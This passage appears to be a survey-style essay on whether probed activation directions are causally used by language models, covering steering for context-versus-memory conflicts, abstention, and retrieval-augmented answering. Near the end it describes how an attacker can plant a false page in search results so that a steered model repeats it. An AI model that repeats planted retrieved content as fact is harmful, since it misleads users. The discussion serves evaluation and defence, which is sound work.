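A probe shows only that a property correlates with some pattern in the activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts refusals from one layer. Something computed in an earlier layer may cause both the pattern and the refusals, in which case changing the pattern would not change the refusals.

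Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found such a mismatch within a single probe. They applied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B to true-or-false questions that the model was told to answer deceptively, and split the probe's direction into SAE features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. The contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

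Steering can also mislead because an edit can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is dormant in normal use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. In their toy network, an input *x* produces the state (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals *x*. Inputs of 1 and 3 therefore give the states (1,0,1) and (3,0,3). Replacing the first state's value along the direction (1,1,0)/√2 with the second state's value changes the first state to (2,1,1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The edit changed the output through the second coordinate, which is zero in every unedited state, and left the third coordinate, which normally carries the input to the output, unchanged.

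For some purposes, it does not matter whether the model itself relies on the direction. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue for judging interpretability research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. By that standard, a vector that makes a model follow a company's documents is useful whatever pathway it works through. Reliance matters more when conditions change. If a vector works through a dormant pathway, its success on short trivia passages gives little reason to expect success on long contracts, and monitoring the direction in normal use would not reveal which source the model was following.

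### The same claim with high and low authority

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether a model relies on the direction when the prompt contradicts what it has learned. Each prompt makes a false claim about the colour of something, such as grass, and then asks what colour it is. The high-authority version states that the grass is "definitely purple", and the low-authority version reports "an unverified rumor" that it is purple. Both versions make the same false claim, so any difference in how often the model answers "purple" comes from how the prompt presents the claim.

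The researchers computed the direction from other prompts, in which the statement about the colour is true. These prompts also came in high- and low-authority versions, and the direction is the difference in means between the two versions. In these prompts, context and memory both support "green", so the direction cannot simply encode which of two conflicting answers the model chose.

At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, adding this vector to low-authority prompts with α = 4 raised the context-following rate from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting it from high-authority prompts with α = 3 lowered the rate from 0.90 to 0.06. In 76% of cases, the colour named in the prompt gained more than any of the other 11, so the vector did not just favour one colour. However, these edits are three or four times as large as the average difference between the high- and low-authority prompts used to compute the vector. They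 show that a large change along the direction controls the answer, but not what the direction does at its ordinary values.

### Swapping natural values

An interchange test inserts only values that occur in unedited runs. Shih and colleagues use the kind of swap with which Minder and colleagues trained their context-or-memory direction, but here the direction is fixed before the test. With *s* for the direction scaled to length 1, a low-authority prompt gets the value from its high-authority counterpart:

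*h*<sub>L</sub>′ = *h*<sub>L</sub> + (*s* · *h*<sub>H</sub> − *s* · *h*<sub>L</sub>)*s*.

They also make the reverse swap, and repeat both at eight layers, from 10 to 24 in Qwen.

The result is a score called gap closure. With *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> for the context-following rates on unedited high- and low-authority prompts, it is

[(*p*<sub>L←H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>) + (*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>H←L</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>),

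where the arrows mark the rates after a swap. Suppose the unedited rates are 0.90 and 0.14, and the swaps change them to 0.64 and 0.40. Each rate has moved by 0.26, the original gap is 0.76, and the gap closure is 0.52/0.76, or 68%.

Shih and colleagues measured a gap closure of 68% in Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 61–75%), 56% in Llama-3.1-8B (48–64%) and 30% in OLMo-2-7B (25–37%). Swaps along random directions closed almost none of the gap. The formula adds the changes in both prompts and divides by one gap, so completely exchanging the prompts' behaviour would score 200%. On average, each swap moved the rate by about 34% of the gap in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The activation direction contributes to the choice, but most of authority's effect on the answer probably doesn't pass through it.

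Stricter controls weaken the result outside Qwen. One set of control directions came from differences between real activations, with the authority component removed. The authority swap had about seven times the effect of the strongest of these in Qwen, but only 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. Another set consisted of random directions weighted towards the dimensions in which real activations vary most. The swap had 7.0 times their effect in Qwen, 1.2 times in Llama and only marginally more in OLMo. The researchers chose the layers in Qwen and used similar relative depths in Llama and OLMo, which may have put those two models at a disadvantage.

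### Extra dimensions and other tasks

One direction accounts for a third of the effect, and swapping more dimensions might capture the rest. Shih and colleagues tested this in Qwen on 24 subjects they had not used to compute any direction. With one dimension, the average one-way effect was 33% of the gap, which confirms the earlier result on new facts. With two, three and four dimensions, it rose to 69%, 76% and 84%.

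They then repeated the procedure 99 times with shuffled authority labels. Two dimensions found with shuffled labels did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 runs, and four dimensions did so in 66. The extra dimensions therefore change answers without any clear connection to authority. One likely reason is that swapping more dimensions brings the edit closer to replacing the whole activation, which would change the answer whatever the individual dimensions represent.

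The direction also depends on the task. The researchers built a second set of prompts about what objects are made of and tested each task's direction on both tasks. The values they swapped always came from the task under test.

| Task under test | Gap closure with its own direction | Gap closure with the other task's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |

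On materials, the direction from the colour task did barely better than the strongest control, which closed 4.3% of the gap. The values transferred much better. When the researchers kept the materials direction but inserted values from colour prompts, they closed 68.4% of the gap, compared with 7.7% when they broke the link between the values and authority. Average high and low values worked about as well as values from individual prompts. A developer who moves from trivia to contracts may therefore need to compute a new direction, though a simple high or low setting may be enough after that.

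The gap between how well a direction detected authority and how much it affected the model's answers was larger in tests on facts about states and countries. A direction found on one of these tasks distinguished high from low authority on the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995 at every layer. But swapping along it changed the context-following rate by at most 0.038, while changing the authority wording itself changed the rate by 0.45 to 0.49. The swaps may understate the direction's effect because they edited one layer at a time instead of eight, and single-layer swaps also had smaller effects on the colour task.

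In the same task, the researchers also tested the model without editing its activations, by adding redundant text to the prompts, such as statements that each entity is itself. The effect of authority on the model's choices fell from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states, but authority remained just as easy to decode, so a probe alone would have missed the drop. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect.

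### Detecting a problem and answering anyway

The gap between what a probe can detect and what a model does seems even wider for questions with no known answer. SelfAware is a set of 3,369 questions, about a third of them unanswerable. A linear probe at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separates the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two kinds), but the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

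But the probe may be detecting a style of question. SelfAware takes its answerable questions from trivia collections, while its unanswerable ones include "Did we invent math or discover it?" In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier given only the words in each question reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on this dataset. Activation probes trained on SelfAware were close to chance, at 0.46 to 0.57, at detecting maths problems with missing information.

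Llama's behaviour also fits poorly with the idea that it detects unanswerable questions but does not use the signal. It abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more than on the unanswerable ones. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered lay further towards the unanswerable end of the direction than those it declined. If the signal prompted the model to abstain, the declined questions should lie further towards that end.

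*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of a gap, from ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It measures the margin between a model's score for the most likely token that begins an answer and its score for the most likely token that begins an abstention. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable inputs with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the answer token still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The attention heads and MLPs that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstention, which are often too weak to outweigh them.

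Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that uses these components' outputs to decide whether to abstain did better. It cut abstentions on answerable questions to 12.7% and raised the overall share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports a similar problem in reasoning models, which often detect that a question lacks necessary information but keep reasoning and answer it anyway. Training that rewards a short abstention after detection narrows the gap between detecting missing information and abstaining.

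### Hazards that a probe detects and steering misses

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could close such a gap in medicine. Of its 400 patient cases, 144 contained a hazard that required urgent action. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of these hazards (45%), while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

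Basu and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe it as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. They subtract the model's 45% detection rate, taken at one cut-off, from the probe's AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks cases, so the result has no clear meaning. Their keyword search also missed warnings addressed to someone other than the patient, and a better search raised the model's measured detection rate to 73%.

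They then tried to correct the missed hazards. One method used Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The others used Qwen. Two of these added the difference between the mean activations for detected and missed hazards, at neighbouring layers.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
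| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Difference in means, layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Difference in means, layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, layer 23, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Steering with the difference in means helped at high strength, but even the best setting left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. At α = 1 it corrected five missed hazards and lost five correct detections, no better than a random direction, and there is no random control at α = 10. The counts also leave out the 256 harmless cases, so they don't rule out that the vector made Qwen raise more alarms of every kind, which would also correct missed hazards.

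The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the researchers trained theirs on only these 400 cases and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token, which is far from sparse. The experiment also doesn't directly test whether Qwen uses the information that the probe reads. The steering vector separates detected hazards from missed ones, and its cosine similarity with the direction from harmless to hazardous cases was only 0.50.

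Confidence is a more promising candidate for a signal that models use. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. For each 0.1 increase in confidence, the model abstained about 12 percentage points less often, and confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. This result comes from natural variation in confidence, but it is only a correlation.

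The same researchers attribute 67% of the effect of steering Gemma 3 27B to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the answers. Part of that figure follows from the definitions, because the model abstains when the abstention option is the most probable. A measure that includes that option's probability therefore already contains much of the outcome.

### Checks on a claimed direction

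Testing whether a model uses a direction requires checking whether changing the prompt changes the unedited model's answer. If it doesn't, there is no effect for the direction to explain. When Shih and colleagues changed "I might be wrong" to "I am certain", Qwen's choices moved by only about 0.01, and the direction from this contrast had little steering effect.

Another useful test swaps the direction's natural values between matched prompts and, for comparison, swaps the entire activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend the full swap as a reference because it involves no training. A trained direction can have a larger effect than the full swap if the rest of the activation counteracts the change. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change the model's judgement of a film review had 8.5 times the effect of the full swap at one word in layer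 10. Freezing the model's attention patterns removed 89% of the direction's effect. Most of the excess comes from training the direction to have as large an effect as possible. Under simplifying assumptions, a difference in means has the same effect as the full swap, so it is less prone to this problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against concluding that the model uses a place where the direction changes the answer but the full swap has no effect.

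This comparison would not catch the toy network's false pathway, because there the partial and full swaps have the same effect. Checking whether the edited activations resemble natural ones helps but is not decisive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that values that are each natural can combine into an unnatural activation. For example, two points might lie on a circle of radius *r*, one directly to the right of the centre and one directly above it. Combining the first point's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical one gives a point √2 *r* from the centre, outside the circle. Such a departure is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, but harmless if later layers ignore it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that distance from natural activations rises in both cases, so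 measuring it cannot distinguish them.

The controls should include directions built from real activations and directions computed with shuffled labels, especially when researchers swap several dimensions at once. The test should also cover new subjects, longer prompts and at least one other task, editing the same number of layers each time. If the direction fails on the new task, researchers can compute a new one for that task to see whether the method fails there or only the original direction does.

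To be useful in practice, the direction also has to work better than an instruction. Kamiński and colleagues built a gate that makes a model abstain when a probe classifies the question as unanswerable. Across four models, the gated models behaved correctly on 52% to 61% of questions, compared with 32% to 43% for the models alone. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary achieved 58% to 66%, and did better than the gate in every model.

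## Effects on retrieval-augmented answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step chooses the passages. For the head-office question, it might return the press release about Bristol, an article about another firm, a page from before the move, or a deliberately misleading page. NQ-Swap and ConFiQA leave out most of this variety. Two papers from 2026 test steering under messier conditions, and they reach different conclusions partly because they score different things.

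### A direction from short conflicts

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compute a direction from simple conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt, then apply it to retrieval. For each question, such as "What is the capital of France?", they use one prompt with the question alone and another that first states a false answer, such as that the capital is Lyon. They keep a question only if the model answers it and four paraphrases correctly without the false statement, but gives the false answer with it. Unlike in ContextFocus, every example therefore shows the model switching from its memory to the statement in the prompt.

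The vector is the average activation when the prompt contains only the question, minus the average when it also contains the passage, both measured at the prompt's last token. A positive α steers the model towards its memory, and a negative α steers it towards the passage. The edit changes the activation of one token in one layer.

Lou and colleagues choose the layer where the cosine similarity between the two averages is lowest. For example, if the averages are (3,1) and (2,1) at one layer and (3,1) and (1,3) at another, the similarities are 0.99 and 0.60, so they choose the second layer. They exclude the final layer, where the averages may differ only because the model has already computed different answers. The chosen layer is 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 in Qwen3-8B.

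The layer can be chosen without generating steered answers, and a later sweep confirmed that layers with low similarity generally steered better. Where the vector is added within the layer also matters. Adding it before the MLP instead of after raised Mistral's context-following rate from 60.2% to 71.1% but lowered Gemma's from 65.4% to 53.2%.

The table compares context-following rates on NQ-Swap, in percent. It includes two methods not described earlier. CK-PLUG, by Bi, Liu and colleagues, adjusts next-token probabilities, and CSKS, by Wang and colleagues, shifts them using the difference between two small models.

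| Method | Proposed by | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 49.4 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| ContextFocus | Anand and colleagues | 56.8 | 42.3 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| Context-or-memory direction | Minder and colleagues | 52.3 | 46.1 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| CSKS | Wang and colleagues | 57.2 | 49.7 | 62.9 | 56.8 |
| CK-PLUG | Bi and colleagues | 53.4 | 55.2 | 64.3 | 57.7 |
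| PH3 | Jin and colleagues | 52.4 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 49.1 |
| JuICE | Li, Chen and Tong | 54.5 | 48.4 | 66.9 | 58.3 |
| SpARE | Zhao and colleagues | 52.7 | 54.4 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| New direction | Lou and colleagues | 55.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 60.2 |

On Llama, ContextFocus and CSKS both score higher than the 55.5 that the paper prints in bold as the best result. The new direction scores highest on Qwen and Mistral, by one or two points, and SpARE scores highest on Gemma. Vectors made from randomly split examples left the rates almost unchanged, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the gains.

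Steering helps less when the passage is already persuasive. As Lou and colleagues increased the strength of the evidence for the false answer in steps from 1 to 8, Llama's context-following rate without steering rose from 49.4% to 73.5%, and the gain from steering shrank from 6.1 points to 1.3.

### Conflicting, true and irrelevant passages

Lou and colleagues built two more vectors in the same way to test whether their original vector represents only the presence of extra text. One used true passages, and the other used passages that belonged to a different question. They steered with all three vectors on four datasets of conflicts, including Macnoise and MemoTrap, in which the model is told to give a familiar phrase an unusual ending. The table shows the average change across the four, in percentage points.

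| Passage used to build the vector | Steering towards the passage: more context answers | Steering towards memory: more memory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 15.6 | 33.3 |
| True | 5.9 | 23.1 |
| Irrelevant | 5.1 | 23.8 |

Building the vectors from examples where the passage conflicts with the model's memory roughly triples the effect of steering towards the passage. Vectors built without any conflict are still more than two-thirds as effective at steering towards memory, so much of that effect may come from making the model process the prompt as if it contained no passage. The three vectors point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90.

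Steering also makes some correct answers wrong when there is no conflict. On questions the unsteered model had answered correctly, steering towards the passage reduced accuracy to 85.5% on ParaConflict, 86.7% on Macnoise, 91.1% on MemoTrap and 91.7% on CounterFact. Steering towards memory reduced it to between 80.8% and 98.0%. Accuracy started at 100%, so it could only fall, and without a random vector for comparison, it is unclear how much of the loss any change to the activations would have caused.

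Whether steering is worth this loss depends on how common conflicts are. On Macnoise, the direction from NQ-Swap raised Llama's context-following rate by 7.1 points. If the 13.3-point loss without a conflict also applies to Llama, steering would gain more answers than it lost only if conflicts made up more than about 65% of questions. This estimate assumes the passage is right in every conflict, and the threshold would be higher if it were sometimes wrong.

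The improvement on conflicts may be smaller than it appears from the rates, because strong steering reduced the number of outputs that Lou and colleagues counted as valid. In a test of neighbouring steering strengths on Macnoise, the unsteered model gave 1,047 valid outputs, and its rate of answers from the passage was 27.3%. At the selected strength, the model gave 706 valid outputs, and the rate was 43.8%. If both percentages are shares of valid outputs, the number of answers from the passage rose only from 286 to 309. On ParaConflict, by the same calculation, the number fell from about 1,400 to 1,276.

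### RGB and CRAG

Lou and colleagues tested steering on two retrieval benchmarks, using the same direction, layer and strength as on NQ-Swap. From RGB, they used 100 questions, each with up to three passages that support a false answer. They also sampled 500 questions from CRAG, whose web passages can be long, out of date, noisy or only partly relevant. The table gives scores in percent before and after steering towards the passages.

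| Model | RGB | CRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 → 82.0 | 23.7 → 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 → 79.0 | 27.5 → 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.0 → 88.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.0 → 86.0 | 27.3 → 28.5 |

The RGB score counts the false answer as correct. The improvements Lou and colleagues list include changing the winner of the 2020 American presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump and the winner of the 2018 World Cup final from France to Germany. Llama's rise from 62% to 82% therefore means 20 more false answers per 100 questions. The result is good evidence that a direction found using single short passages also works on several retrieved ones, but it does not show that steering makes RAG answers more accurate.

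CRAG comes closer to measuring that, but the gains there are only 1.1 to 2.5 points. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance, although all four models improved. A vector from randomly split examples raised Llama's score by 1.0 point, about half as much as the real vector did.

On RGB, Llama scored 82% with the new direction, compared with 71% with CK-PLUG and 69% with ContextFocus. Llama's gap between the new direction and CK-PLUG was smaller on CRAG, where CK-PLUG came within two points in all four models.

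The small gains on CRAG are unsurprising because many of its questions involve more than choosing between a passage and the model's memory. The model may have to find the relevant passage among several, compare dates or do arithmetic. In one example, steering corrected the model's answer about which of two films came out first. In another, it corrected the model's answer for Abraham Lincoln's age at his inauguration from 51 to 52.

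The direction of steering in these examples is also unclear. The paper lists them under positive values of α, which it elsewhere defines as steering towards memory, but the answers on RGB show that steering must have favoured the passages. On CRAG, a correct answer could come from either memory or the passages.

### Passages that do not answer the question

RGB's passages all state an answer. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) adds passages that are on topic but do not contain the answer. One question is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The original passage names Arkansas, the altered one names Duke, and the distractor gives only the 1996 winner, Kentucky.

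They built vectors from 256 NQ-Swap examples. The positive group paired an altered passage with the passage's answer, and the negative group paired the same passage with the original answer. They tested five methods on four models:

- difference in means;
- a linear probe;
- a vector trained to make the desired answers more likely;
- ReFT-R1, which combines a probe with a trained vector;
- partial orthogonalisation, which removes part of the overlap between the target direction and a direction to be protected, and then ablates what is left.

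The table shows accuracy before and after steering with the difference in means. The correct answer is the one in the passage when the passage has been altered, and the original answer in the other two columns.

| Model | Altered passage | No passage | Distractor passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
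| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised accuracy by 0.17 on altered passages and lowered it by only 0.01 without a passage, but lowered it by 0.21 with a distractor. A test limited to the first two conditions would have missed that loss. The other three models lost more than four-fifths of their correct answers with a distractor. Across the four models, all five methods gained between 0.08 and 0.27 in accuracy on altered passages and lost between 0.10 and 0.25 with distractors.

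These losses occurred even though Goyal and Daumé had tried to protect the models' memory by adding questions paired with their original answers and no passage to the positive group. Such examples represent answering from memory without a passage, which is different from ignoring a passage that is present. Adding examples that pair a distractor passage with the original answer would be a more direct remedy, but Goyal and Daumé do not report trying it. They warn that a similar remedy for jailbreaks, tuning on known attacks, may not protect against new ones.

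*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) addresses the distinction more directly by building its steering vector from relevant and irrelevant contexts. It finds that making a model copy from the context is easier than making it recall from memory. This is consistent with the losses with distractors, although Lou and colleagues got larger gains from steering towards memory than towards the passage.

Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering makes models more likely to use irrelevant information. Their score does not fully establish this, because it only measures whether the model gives the original answer. Both "Kentucky" and a reply that the passage does not give the 1994 winner count as wrong. Many operators of RAG systems would want the second reply, so the losses include both serious errors and what may be good behaviour.

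If both kinds of reply count as failures, about 81 distractors cancel the gain from 100 altered passages that correct Llama-3.1-8B's memory. The model gains 17 answers per 100 of these passages and loses 21 per 100 distractors.

### Gates that respond to the prompt

*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains small gates that can respond differently to each prompt, rather than adding a fixed vector. The team first released the method as *SHIFT*, describing it as "gate-modulated activation steering".

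The gates act on the MLPs, which earlier research identifies as a main store of parametric knowledge. In each layer, the method multiplies the MLP's output by

*g* = 2σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the activation and *w* and *b* are learned. Training starts with *w* and *b* at zero, so that *g* is 1 and the model is unchanged. A gate of 0.5 would halve what the MLP adds to the residual stream, and a gate of 1.5 would increase it by half. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 131,000 new numbers, or 0.0016% of its size.

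Li and colleagues train the gates with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. About half of the training questions pair a wrong memory with a passage containing the right answer. The others pair a correct memory with a retrieved passage that resembles the question but lacks the answer. The gates therefore have to learn when to use the passage and when to ignore it.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over six question-answering datasets. The F1 score, in percent, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

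| Model's memory | Passage | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from ignoring unhelpful passages, and the model uses helpful ones as well as before. In one example from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the question was which Old Trafford football club Joe Ford had played for, but the passage was about Peter Ford, who played for Port Vale and Stoke City. The original model answered "Unknown", a finetuned version answered "West Ham United", and the gated model correctly answered "Manchester United".

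This is close to the condition in which Goyal and Daumé's vectors failed, but the experiments use different models, passages and scoring. The same procedure produced both the training and test passages, which makes the task easier for the gates. Li and colleagues leave noisier real-world retrieval to future work.

Letting the gates vary with the prompt helped mainly in the smaller model. When Li and colleagues replaced each gate with a fixed number, the average score on three datasets fell from 69.1 to 60.2 in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 79.2 to 78.3 in Qwen3-8B. The larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, going from 74.8% to 74.7%.

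In the same experiments, IRCAN, the neuron-reweighting method, lowered the average F1 score from 56.0 to 45.1 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 75.1 to 74.1 in Qwen3-8B.

### Detecting a conflict before intervening

Steering only when the passage and the model's memory disagree can also limit damage. Zhao and colleagues found that activations in the middle layers indicate whether the two conflict, so a probe there could switch steering on. An unanswerability direction could switch it off when the passages lack the answer.

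*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TCR, a system with a built-in conflict detector. TCR changes the model's input instead of steering its activations. One encoder scores whether the passage matches the question's topic, another scores factual consistency, and a third signal estimates whether the model can answer from memory. A high topic score with a low factual score indicates a conflict. TCR converts the three scores into a vector and places it before the prompt, together with 20 trained vectors that act as an instruction.

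When Ye and colleagues inserted 30% distractors, Llama-3-8B's rate of exactly correct answers fell by 7.2 points with TCR and by 18.4 points with an ordinary prompt. On Natural Questions, with one web page per question, TCR was 54.8% accurate, against 51.2% for Astute RAG, the best of the three other systems tested.

The results on misleading passages are harder to interpret. According to the abstract, TCR reduced the rate at which misleading passages override correct answers by 29.3 points. In the main results for one dataset, however, TCR scores 61.9 and the ordinary prompt 19.5 on a measure labelled as lower-is-better, so either the label is wrong or TCR made the problem worse on that dataset.

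A detector also has to lead to the right decision once it finds a conflict. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why detection alone cannot supply one. If ρ<sub>c</sub> is how often the passage is right when it conflicts with memory, and ρ<sub>m</sub> is how often memory is right, then the odds in favour of the passage are

(ρ<sub>c</sub> / ρ<sub>m</sub>) × *P*(evidence | passage right) / *P*(evidence | memory right).

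Suppose the passage is right in 60% of conflicts and the model's memory in 20%, so the odds favor the passage 3 to 1. A detector that responds equally strongly whichever source is right doesn't change those odds. But the passage might be twice as likely to come from the firm's own website when the passage is right as when memory is right. Learning that it came from there would then raise the odds to 6 to 1.

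Pham Van and Tran tested the decoding method from *AdaCAD*, which gives the passage more weight the more the passage changes the model's predictions. Their benchmark, GRACE, asks the same question with different sets of facts from a knowledge graph. When the facts were wrong, the method's average weight in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 if the model knew the right answer and 0.367 if it did not. When given wrong facts on questions it knew, the model answered incorrectly 69.7% of the time with the method and 19.9% without it. Most of the extra errors replaced abstentions.

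TCR and CK-PLUG also did worse on GRACE than the plain model. The score is correct answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions. Llama scored 27.5 on its own, 17.0 with TCR and 11.4 with CK-PLUG.

### Faithful answers to false documents

In May 2024, a search engine's AI answers included advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran point out that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, which were a joke on a forum and a satirical article. Such answers would score well on a test of context-following, and steering a model more strongly towards the retrieved passage would make them more likely.

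Steering a model towards retrieved passages also makes the system easier to attack. Someone who gets a false page into the search results can mislead the model with less persuasive text, because the steering already makes it favour the page over its memory. If the page falsely states that the firm has moved to Swansea, the steered model is more likely to repeat "Swansea".

No fixed setting avoids the problem. If π is the share of passages whose answer is right, a method that always treats passages the same way has an expected score of

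*S*(π) = π *S*(1) + (1 − π) *S*(0),

where *S*(1) is its score on right passages and *S*(0) its score on wrong ones. Consider a method that scores 70 on right passages and −60 on wrong ones, which is typical of the methods that followed the context on GRACE. At π = 0.9, it scores 57. At π = 0.4, it scores −8, so users would be better off if it declined every question. Pham Van and Tran do not report testing activation steering, but a constant vector at a constant α is a fixed setting in the same sense.

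The researchers' own system uses both the model's knowledge and the retrieved passages. The model runs six times to write down what it knows about the question, and a small network estimates how reliable each note is. The system then compares the candidate answers using π, the assumed share of correct passages, which the user sets. It abstains if no answer is more than 50% likely. When the passages contained wrong facts but the model could answer the questions without them, the system raised Qwen3.5-35B's share of correct answers from 8.2% to 67.0%. It did not help when the model lacked the knowledge. In the main comparison, the researchers set π to the true share of correct passages, which a user would have to estimate.

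A prompt can also impose a fixed preference. One prompt in *FutureBench* (2026) instructs the model to treat a passage as probably wrong if it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. This protects against "Swansea", but it also instructs a model whose stored answer is Leeds to reject the genuine press release. A more selective prompt in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) instructs the model to rely on the passage unless it conflicts with well-established scientific or historical knowledge. A firm's current address isn't that kind of knowledge, so the model could still answer "Bristol".

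### A test set for an operator

An operator considering steering needs results from documents like those the system will retrieve. GRACE's design is useful because it keeps the question fixed and changes only the evidence, so any difference between versions comes from the evidence rather than the difficulty of the question. The next table adapts this design to the head-office question.

| Evidence | Documents in the prompt | Acceptable reply |
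|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The press release about the move | Bristol |
| Irrelevant | An article about another firm's move to Cardiff | The documents do not say |
| Outdated | An old profile that gives Leeds, with and without the press release | Bristol if the press release is present; otherwise Leeds, with the profile's date |
| False | A planted page that gives Swansea, with and without the press release | Bristol if the press release is present; otherwise a reply that does not present Swansea as fact |
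| Missing | The press release with the city removed | The documents do not say |

The operator has to decide beforehand whether the model may answer from memory when the evidence is irrelevant or missing. Goyal and Daumé counted the original answer as correct in these cases, while a firm that wants every answer to come from its own documents would count it as an error. Scoring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately allows either policy. *FutureBench*'s prompts include a fixed "NOT_SUPPORTED" reply, which makes abstentions easy to count.

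The false passages should cover some facts that the model can recall without documents and some that it cannot, because only the first group tests whether steering suppresses correct recall. The operator can sort the questions into these groups by asking each one several times without documents. The test documents should match the number and length of those the search step usually returns, since a vector that works on one paragraph may have a different effect on ten pages.

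The evaluation should then compare steering with the unsteered model, a random vector of the same length, and the best available prompt. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* also includes a length-matched control prompt that has the model restate the question and list key terms without checking for conflicts. A similar control would show whether a conflict-checking prompt helps because of the check or because of the extra steps. With 500 questions for each type of evidence, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so gains as small as those on CRAG would be hard to detect.

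To estimate the overall effect, the operator can weight each result by how often that type of evidence occurs. Suppose 10% of prompts contain a passage that corrects the model's memory, 30% contain only distractors, and the rest contain passages that agree with the model's memory. With Goyal and Daumé's figures for Llama-3.1-8B, steering would gain 1.7 points from the corrections and lose 6.3 points to the distractors, for a net change of −4.6 points before counting any damage to the other 60%.

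False answers on planted documents need a separate limit, because how often these documents appeared in the past does not predict how often they will appear in the future. An attacker can choose a common question and place a false page where the search step will find it. An operator could therefore reject any steering strength that raises the rate of false answers on planted pages above a set level, even if it improves the weighted average.

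## Effects on summaries

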